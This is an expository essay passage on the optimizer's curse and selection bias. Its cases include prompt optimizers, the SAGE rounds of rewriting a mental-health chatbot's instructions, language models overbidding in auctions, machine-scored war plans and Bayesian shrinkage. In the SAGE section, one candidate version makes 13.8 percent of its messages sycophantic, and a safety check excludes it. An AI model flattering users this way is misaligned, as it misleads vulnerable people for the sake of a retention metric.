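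Later rounds overstated their gains less than the model predicted. Hu and Tang suggest that once a version has won with a lucky score, its rivals have to beat that score to replace it. A lucky war plan could survive later reviews for the same reason, even if some newer plans were better.

Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But better estimates do not necessarily improve the choice of which version to adopt. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for adopting a new version, and none reliably did better over a whole run than adopting whichever version scored highest.

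Selection can also make a developer think that a tool has missed a good option. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 runs of a prompt optimizer to see whether it had discarded a candidate better than its final choice. Comparing that choice with whichever of the 5 to 17 candidates scored best on the test data favors candidates with lucky scores. When the researchers instead picked the best candidate on one half of the data and scored it on the other, the apparent loss from discarding it disappeared, and the candidates were practically equivalent.

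Some AI agents retest the options they rank highest. In one run in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent reran its best prompt, got a score 4.2 points lower, and decided to trust only consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points. This is a single example, but the agent doubted its top option, which most people in Tong and colleagues' experiments did not do.

Selection is not always the cause of a disappointing retest. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared ways to find transformations for training neural networks. A brute-force method tried thousands of candidates, scoring each with a short, unreliable training run, while other methods used language models to propose candidates. In one set of tests, scores from the short runs had almost no correlation with results from longer training, and the brute-force method had the highest average score but the lowest average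 result.

If the scores were pure noise, though, picking the highest should yield average candidates, not the worst ones. The brute-force candidates may have been worse from the start. The paper acknowledges that distinguishing between the two explanations would require retraining a random sample of those candidates.

### Eight rounds of improving a chatbot

A small overestimate can become large if a developer repeats the selection and adds up the gains. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that study a chatbot's failures and rewrite its instructions. The researchers used it for eight rounds on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, to improve next-day retention, the share of users who return the next day.

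In each round, SAGE analyzed recent conversations and proposed new instructions, which clinicians then reviewed. One to three new versions ran alongside the current one for about 48 hours, with each user assigned a version at random. The team excluded any version that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, and adopted the remaining one with the largest measured gain in retention. In the third round no new version qualified, so the team kept the current one.

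| Round | Measured gain | Standard error | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 1.63% |
| 2 | 2.45% | 2.74% | 1.48% |
| 3 | none adopted | – | 0.00% |
| 4 | 1.52% | 4.46% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 2.56% |
| 6 | 1.77% | 2.42% | 1.30% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 2.16% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 2.53% |

The measured gains of the adopted versions compound to a total improvement of 29.4 percent. But the team adopted those versions because their measured gains were high. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by shrinkage, which moved each gain toward the average for all 19 versions tested, about 1 percent, and moved the noisier gains further. The adjusted gains compound to 13.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 22.7 percent.

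The first round's measured gain was the second largest but the least precise, so the adjustment removed almost three quarters of it. The fifth round had a smaller measured gain than the first but the largest gain after adjustment.

As a check, the researchers simulated the selection process. The winners' measured gains were too high by a total of 15.6 points over the eight rounds, or about 2 points per round. After subtracting this bias, the researchers found a total improvement of 11.1 percent. Each round had at most three new versions to choose from, so the error in any one round was small, but the errors accumulated because each round's winner became the starting point for the next.

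Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7 percent over the same period. This is close to the adjusted figure, but Zhu and colleagues do not count it as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways. The team never tested the final instructions directly against the original ones, because its policy was not to keep users on instructions it believed were worse.

Correcting the retention figure for selection also cannot show whether retention was the right thing to measure. In the fourth round, a version that kept conversations brief had an acceptable gain in retention, but 13.8 percent of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 percent for the current version. The separate check excluded the brief version.

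### Language models as bidders

Language models can also suffer the winner's curse when they bid in auctions. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions for an item worth between $20 and $29 to every bidder. They gave each bidder an estimate within $20 of the true value and told it to maximize its expected profit.

They tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3-8B. For GPT-4o they also varied the number of bidders:

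| Number of bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 |

GPT-4o clearly overbid in the first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, and its losses grew with the number of bidders. Kagel and Levin's human bidders also did worse in larger groups. In the second-price auctions, winners lost money on average only with six or more bidders.

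The winner's curse may not explain all of this. If the auctions with seven bidders used the same range of values, the item was worth $24.50 on average, so the average winning bid was about $30, which is more than the item could have been worth. A bidder that knew the range could have avoided this without considering its rivals, so GPT-4o seems to have neglected its prior as well as what winning implied.

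GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly when each bidder had a private value. In the common-value auctions, it still made substantial errors, about half as large as GPT-4o's in the first-price format. These errors probably came from a failure to account for what winning implies about the item's value, rather than from the arithmetic of bidding. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

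*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also tested versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions. When their estimates were high, both bid somewhat below them but still too much, and suffered the winner's curse. Showing them the results of earlier auctions reduced the problem. A model advising a government might make a similar mistake about an enemy that has refused a generous offer, and it would have few earlier crises to learn from.

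### Plans of attack written by machines

The Air Force's figures on the speed and viability of machine-written plans do not show whether the top-ranked plan is as good as its score suggests. Finding out would require comparing the score with the plan's results, or at least with a separate evaluation.

If an AI agent scored 300 equally good plans, and the scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, the top score would be about 17 points too high on average. Plans from one program would probably share many of their errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate would be about 9 points.

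In the earlier model, each attack is worse than the settlement by one standard deviation of the error. With a correlation of 0.75, the chance of a mistaken attack rises from 40 percent with ten plans to about 70 percent with 300. Faster software alone could therefore make a planner much more likely to attack by mistake.

Suppose the software scores each plan by running it once through a combat simulator. Running the top-scoring plan again with new random events would show whether it had been lucky the first time. But if the simulated enemy air defenses are weaker than the real ones, they will be too weak in every run. A search through hundreds of plans will tend to pick the ones that benefit most from that error, such as plans that send aircraft straight over the defenses.

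*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows that this kind of error is hard to remove from inside a model. Analysts often fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model to predict the policy's benefit. They may defend the prediction on the grounds that the model is accurate and of the right form, that the past data came from randomized treatment, or that they chose and evaluated the policy on separate parts of the data. The paper proves that this method can predict large false benefits even when all of this is true.

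By analogy, a second evaluation of a war plan needs evidence that the original simulator did not use. This could come from a field exercise or from a simulator that another team built from different intelligence. A commander who sees only the winning plan should also ask how many others the software ranked.

### What a crisis simulation would have to record

Researchers can have language models play governments in a simulated crisis and count how often they attack, but a high count would not by itself show the optimizer's curse. A model might attack because its instructions reward victory, because it is imitating stories in which crises end in war, or because attacking is the best move under the simulation's rules. To test for the curse, researchers would need to compare the model's estimate of its chosen attack's value with the attack's actual value, and vary the number of plans the model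 could choose from.

Researchers could first have a language model write 64 plans of attack for one crisis. A scorer with imperfect intelligence would predict each plan's payoff, and the researchers would save every prediction. As in the war game for officers, each plan's true value would be its average result over thousands of simulated runs. In separate trials, the model playing the government would see 1, 4, 16 or all 64 plans with their predicted payoffs, then choose between attacking and a fixed settlement.

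The researchers should draw the smaller sets at random from the same 64 plans. A model asked for 64 plans may include stranger ones than a model asked for one, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of selection. They should also repeat the test with many crises, since a single set of 64 plans might contain an unusually good one by chance.

For example, suppose the settlement is worth 50 and the plans are worth 44 on average. The plans' true values have a standard deviation of 3, the errors in the predictions are independent with a standard deviation of 6, and the model attacks whenever the top prediction is above 50. The results should then look like this:

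| Number of plans shown | Average top prediction | Average true value of that plan | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 19% |
| 4 | 50.9 | 45.4 | 56% |
| 16 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 96% |
| 64 | 59.7 | 47.1 | over 99.9% |

The model finds better plans when it has more to choose from, but even the highest-scoring of 64 plans is worth less on average than the settlement. The difference between the second and third columns is the expected disappointment. It grows from row to row because of selection, whereas a scorer with a constant bias toward war would add the same amount to every row.

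The researchers should also keep the predictions and true values from trials that ended in a settlement, for the same reason a historian needs estimates from crises that ended peacefully.

To test whether the model corrects for selection without being told to, the researchers could show it all 64 plans and then ask it to estimate again the payoff of the one with the highest prediction. In this example, a model that corrected fully for selection would lower the figure by about 12.6 points and choose the settlement.

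## Shrinking the estimates before choosing

In the simulated crisis with 64 plans of attack, a model that corrected fully for selection would lower the top prediction from 59.7 to 47.1. This correction requires knowing what plans of this kind are usually worth and how noisy the predictions are. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the estimates before choosing, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism."

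The formula is simple if true values and errors both follow bell curves. Write *μ* for an option's true value and *x* for its estimate. The prior for *μ* has a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *τ*, and the error in *x* has a standard deviation of *σ*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible *μ* by the probability that an option with that value would get the estimate *x*. The product is proportional to

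exp[−(*μ* − *m*)²/(2*τ*²) − (*x* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²)]

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where

(*μ* − *m*)/*τ*² = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*²

Solving for *μ* gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = *m* + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*x* − *m*)

The fraction in brackets is the weight on the estimate, and it equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the options. In the simulated crisis, *m* is 44, *τ* is 3 and *σ* is 6, so the weight is 9/45, or 0.2, and the top prediction shrinks to 44 + 0.2 × 15.7 = 47.1.

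The planner whose staff scored a plan at 56 had a prior mean of 40, and the staff's errors had a standard deviation of 6 points. If the true values of such attacks also have a standard deviation of 6, the weight on the score is one half and the posterior mean is 48, below the offer of 50. If their standard deviation is 12, the posterior mean is 52.8 and the planner should attack. The more the true values vary, the more likely a high score is to reflect a good plan.

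### Why the number of plans drops out

A planner knows a plan's score and wants its true value. If the plan scores 56, the planner needs the average true value of plans that score 56, which is the posterior mean. Unbiased scoring means only that plans worth 48 score 48 on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. The estimates determine which option that is, and its expected value given those estimates is its posterior mean by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall. This rule also does at least as well on average as picking the highest raw estimate, because no other option has a higher expected value given the same estimates.

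The formula does not include the number of options. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, a plan that scores 56 is worth 48 on average, whether it was the only plan or the best of 300. A longer list will usually contain more plans that score 56, but that does not change the share of them that are good rather than lucky.

This depends on what the staff reports. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases from product testing at Meta. A Bayesian analyst needs no extra correction if the company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, but does need one if the company tests one change many times and the analyst looks only at the tests that went well. Similarly, if a staff scored one plan ten times and reported only the highest score, a reported score of 56 would mean that the plan is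 worth about 45, not 48.

### Ten plans and one settlement

When ten plans are each worth −1 and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate averages +0.54, and a planner who takes that figure at face value rejects a settlement worth 0. Suppose the planner applies the formula with *τ* and *σ* both equal to 1. With a prior mean of −1, the posterior mean is

−1 + ½ × (0.54 + 1) = −0.23

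and the planner settles. With a prior mean of +1, it is

1 + ½ × (0.54 − 1) = +0.77

and the planner attacks. The second correction raises the estimate, because 0.54 is a low score for a plan of a kind that is usually worth 1. The estimate is the same in both cases, so the prior determines whether there is a war.

A correct prior makes the planner better off. In the earlier example with plans that really differ, their true values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are the same size. A planner who uses the formula attacks only if the top score is above 1:

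| Number of plans | Chance of attacking, raw scores | Average gain per crisis, raw scores | Chance of attacking, shrunken scores | Average gain per crisis, shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | −0.02 | 8% | +0.03 |
| 10 | 94% | +0.13 | 56% | +0.21 |

With ten plans, the correction prevents about two fifths of the wars and increases the average gain by more than half. It also makes the planner's expectations accurate. When the planner attacks, it expects to gain 0.37 and does so on average, whereas with raw scores it expected 1.28 and gained 0.14.

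### When the order changes

If all ten plans have the same prior and equally noisy scores, the formula moves every score toward the same point by the same proportion. The ranking stays the same, and only the comparison with the settlement changes.

Unequal noise can change the ranking. Suppose the attack and the settlement share a prior mean of 4 and a *τ* of 4:

| | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
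|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Settlement | 6 | 2 | 0.80 | 5.6 |

The attack's estimate is much higher but so noisy that the planner should settle. Attacking would be the better choice if the standard deviation of the estimate's error were below about 6.6.

The blogger titotal simulated such choices with 30 charity projects in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The projects' true values all came from the same bell curve, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the 15 speculative projects as for the 15 with good evidence. A speculative project had the highest raw estimate 93 percent of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. The formula gave a weight of 0.2 to the speculative estimates and 0.8 to the others. After the correction, the top project was a well-supported one 90 percent of the time, and choosing between the two groups this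 way was right about 75 percent of the time.

The weight on an estimate depends on how *τ* compares with *σ*, so noise alone is not a reason to mark an option down. If the true values of attacks had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 4, the weight on the attack's estimate would be 0.8. Its posterior mean would then be 8.8, well above the settlement, and a planner who automatically distrusted uncertain options would miss it.

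### Estimating the prior from the plans themselves

The most direct source for a prior is a record of how similar options turned out. Without such a record, an analyst can estimate the prior from the options under consideration, a method called empirical Bayes. The SAGE team adjusted its chatbot results in a similar way.

*Valuing Winners* describes a simple form that uses the average of all the estimates as *m*. The variance of the estimates (the square of their standard deviation) comes partly from real differences and partly from error, so subtracting the error variance, *σ*², leaves an estimate of *τ*². The ten plans for taking the province scored between 34 and 56. If they averaged 44 with a standard deviation of 7, their variance was 49. Subtracting 36 for error leaves 13, so the weight is 13/49, or 0.27. The top plan's score then falls from 56 to 47.2.

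Ten scores are too few for a reliable answer, though. A 95 percent confidence interval for their underlying variance runs from about 23 to 163. At the low end, the plans don't differ and the best one is worth 44, while at the high end the best one is worth 53.4 and the planner should attack. *Valuing Winners* lists this imprecision as a main weakness of empirical Bayes, along with a tendency to undervalue an option that really is much better than the rest.

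If all ten plans are based on too low an estimate of the enemy's strength, their average of 44 is too high, and shrinking toward it does not remove the mistake. A shared error also does not help one plan outscore another, so a planner who treats the errors as independent shrinks the differences between plans too much. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, only 9 of the 49 points of variance between plans would come from error. The weight would be 0.82 and the top plan would get 53.8, but the average of 44 could easily be 5 points off.

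*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a partial remedy that Smith and Winkler suggest. The analyst shrinks each estimate toward a point between the average of the current estimates and a prior mean from outside them. If earlier attacks were worth 40 on average, using that as the prior mean would lower all ten scores together.

### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

Meta runs so many experiments that it can estimate a prior from past results. But ordinary shrinkage lowers a very large result by the same proportion as a small one, so the few product changes that really do have large effects end up with estimates that are too low. Mudd and colleagues developed Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage to avoid this. For each experiment, it replaces *τ*² in the formula with

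[(*x* − *m*)² + *τ*²]/4

An estimate far from the prior mean therefore gets a weight close to 1 and hardly shrinks.

To test the method, they used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants, and compared each estimate with the result of the repeat:

| Method | Average absolute error, × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

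Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12 percent and hybrid shrinkage by 21 percent. These figures probably understate the improvement, since the repeats contain noise that no correction could remove. Shrinkage had a negligible effect on the confidence intervals. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that 90 percent intervals contained the repeat result 91 or 92 percent of the time with all three methods.

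In simulations, ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was exactly right. It could do worse than no correction when the prior was wrong because extreme true effects were far more common than a bell curve allows. Hybrid shrinkage beat the uncorrected estimates in every setting tested, though not always by much.

For the planner with a prior mean of 40 and *τ* and *σ* both equal to 6, the two methods give these values:

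| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| 56 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| 70 | 55.0 | 66.0 |

For the plan with a score of 56, the choice of method decides whether to accept the offer of 50.

Hybrid shrinkage treats an extreme estimate as a sign of an extreme true value. This makes sense at Meta, where each estimate is an average over many participants and huge errors should be rare. But a war plan's score may depend on a single assumption that could be badly wrong. Suppose one score in 20 contains a blunder, which raises the standard deviation of its error from 6 to 30. A plan with a score of 56 is then worth 47.5 on average, but a plan with a score of 70 is worth only 43.6, because there is an 82 percent chance that such a high score comes from a blunder. Hybrid shrinkage would value the second plan at 66. Before using either method, a planner needs to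 know whether extreme scores usually come from unusually good plans or from blunders.

### Scoring the winner again

A fresh evaluation of the chosen plan requires no prior. If a second staff scores the plan using independent information, the error in their score has nothing to do with why the first staff ranked it highest. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the second score is unbiased if the second staff's estimates are unbiased in general. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* explains why running the same model again would not be enough.

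Suppose the planner attacks only if the second score also beats the settlement. With ten plans worth −1 and errors of 1, this reduces the chance of a mistaken attack from 82 percent to 13 percent. But the planner is then selecting on the second score too. In the 13 percent of cases where the planner still attacks, that score averages +0.53, as it would for a planner who had only one plan. A planner with a good prior should combine both scores with it, because the first score still contains information.

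If intelligence is limited, saving some of it for the second evaluation makes the first choice worse. Suppose two plans are worth 50 and 44 points, and a staff using all its intelligence would score each with an error of 6. It would pick the worse plan 24 percent of the time and lose 1.4 points on average. If it used only half the intelligence to choose, the errors would grow to 8.5, and it would pick the worse plan 31 percent of the time and lose 1.9 points on average.

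### Different aims need different corrections

*Valuing Winners* calls this loss regret, meaning the best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value. It distinguishes regret from two measures of overestimation, which are the highest estimate minus the chosen option's true value and the highest estimate minus the best option's true value. The first measure equals the second plus the regret. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options with a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average and the best option's value by 0.22, so the average regret is 0.32.

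A correction can reduce one of these without reducing the others. *Valuing Winners* tested several methods in simulations, including one designed to resemble experiments on the website-testing platform Optimizely, where an estimated 82 percent of treatments have no effect. The recommendations for that setting depend on the aim:

| Aim | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Predict the chosen option's value without bias | Cross-fitting |
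| Keep squared errors small | Bayesian shrinkage |
| Give a reliable confidence interval | Empirical likelihood |
| Choose the best option | No correction |

Cross-fitting splits the data in two, chooses an option with each half, estimates its value with the other half, and averages the two results. Empirical likelihood builds the interval from the data without assuming a bell curve. With more treatments, corrections based on repeatedly resampling the data became more competitive at reducing bias and squared error.

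No correction was best for choosing because the treatment groups were all the same size, so their estimates were about equally noisy. When one estimate is much noisier than another, as with the attack and the settlement, shrinkage can improve the choice too.

A general supplying an attack the government has already chosen needs an unbiased prediction of how it will go, while a cabinet that is still deciding needs to know whether the attack is better than the settlement. The cabinet's decision is similar to what *Valuing Winners* calls a champion-challenger test, in which new versions of a product compete with an established one. Removing bias often makes an estimate noisier, so the analyst may no longer be able to tell whether the challenger is better, and a company could miss a useful improvement. A cabinet that settles whenever the comparison is unclear would miss some good attacks, but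 if the settlement offer is fair, it would avoid more bad ones.

### Too few wars to learn from

Meta can check its prior against thousands of experiments, but no government has fought that many wars. In the dispute over the province, an attack is worth 86 points if it succeeds and −14 if it fails. Because the outcomes are so far apart, a planner would need about 100 comparable wars to estimate the average value of an attack with a standard error of 5 points.

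A record of victories and defeats, however long, cannot be used on its own to estimate *τ*. Attackers would win 60 percent of the time if every attack had a 60 percent chance of success, but also if half the attacks had an 80 percent chance and half had a 40 percent chance. To tell these cases apart, the planner would have to compare past outcomes with the scores that staffs gave beforehand. With *τ* and *σ* both equal to 6, estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 3,500 wars. Even then, the data would come only from plans that some government chose to carry out.

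Officials make forecasts about smaller matters much more often than about wars, so a government could use those forecasts to measure how noisy its staff's judgments are. Friedman's survey of officials collected tens of thousands of such judgments. But a staff may make different mistakes about an invasion than about the size of NATO's budget.

A planner who is unsure of the prior may choose a very wide one to be safe. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that this leaves part of the curse in place. In the example with ten plans that really differ, the true *τ* is 1. If the planner assumes it is 3, the weight on the estimates rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected disappointment from the top plan is 0.87, only a fifth less than the 1.09 expected without any correction.

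### Robustness instead of a prior

Ben-Haim responds to the Bayesian solution by asking of its probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" His alternative is to set the lowest acceptable result and choose the option whose estimate could be furthest off while still delivering it. For a single option, its robustness is

(estimate − required minimum)/size of the error

The size of the error here is a rough scale for how wrong the estimate could be, and the method assigns no probabilities to errors. With the same attack (estimated at 10 with an error of 10) and settlement (estimated at 6 with an error of 2), the results are:

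| Required minimum | Robustness of the attack | Robustness of the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A government that needs at least 4 should settle, and one that needs at least 5.5 should attack. The method shows explicitly how the choice depends on the government's goal, which is useful if a government would fall after accepting a poor settlement. It also favors well-understood options when the requirement is modest.

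But robustness does not correct for selection. If the planner needs at least 50, a plan with a score of 56 and an error of 6 has a robustness of 1. The chance that the score is more than 6 points too high is 16 percent for a plan chosen before scoring, but 82 percent for the highest-scoring of ten equally good plans. The planner would need to calculate robustness from a fresh score or a corrected one.

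### Can ignorance become a prior?

Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler, has a broader objection to the Bayesian solution. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) borrows the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with one that looks simple but is even harder. Correcting an estimate is easy for someone who has a prior, but finding a justified prior may be harder than the original decision.

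Chris Smith accepts the Bayesian solution for organizations with plenty of data on past estimates and results. Without such data, people sometimes assign equal probabilities to every possibility or rely on intuition. Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." For example, Smith first puts the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A number reached this way can look as well founded as the odds of a coin toss and can determine a decision. Smith later clarified in a comment that Bayesian methods are technically correct but have limited use where people can't quantify what matters.

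Coverage Critic recommends being skeptical of models outside the conditions they were tested in, looking at a problem with several models, and favoring projects with observable results. The last suggestion is hard to follow for a war, since a government can't fight a small trial version first. Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. But a planner who ranks hundreds of plans by how many models predict success is still picking the highest score, and the top plan will probably owe part of its score to luck.

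A planner who refuses to choose a prior still uses one implicitly. Taking the score of 56 at face value means giving it a weight of 1, the weight the formula gives for an infinitely wide prior. That amounts to assuming that attacks vary enormously in value, which is harder to defend than most rough guesses at a prior.

A planner can instead calculate which priors would justify the attack. With a weight of one half, a score of 56 beats the offer of 50 only if the prior mean is above 44, which requires attacks of this kind to succeed more than 58 percent of the time. If the scores are reliable enough to deserve a weight of 0.8, a success rate above 40 percent is enough. The planner then only has to judge whether the true rate is above the threshold. The record since 1500 that Johnson and colleagues cite might support the attack even with a weight of one half, but the record since 1945, when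 attackers lost most of their wars, would not. Both records include only wars that leaders thought worth starting, so the average plan on a staff's list would probably succeed less often.

### Adding the enemy's answer

Shrinking each plan's score separately, even with the right prior, doesn't account for what the enemy's behavior reveals. In the earlier example with two kinds of enemy, a war was worth 40 to a state before it made its offer and 15 after the enemy refused. The 40 was already a correct average, so shrinking it toward the prior would have changed nothing.

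The state has to apply Bayes' rule to the refusal as well as to its own intelligence. Suppose strong and weak enemies are equally common, and the state receives a report that this enemy is weak. Such reports are right four times out of five, so the chance that the enemy is strong falls to 20 percent. War is worth 15 against a strong enemy and 65 against a weak one, which makes it worth 55 on average. The state makes its low offer, and the enemy refuses. If every strong enemy would refuse, and so would half of the weak ones because they care so much about the prize, the chance that the enemy is strong rises to one third and war is worth about 48. If no weak enemy would refuse, the report was wrong and war is worth 15. A planner who updated only on the report would still value the war at 55.
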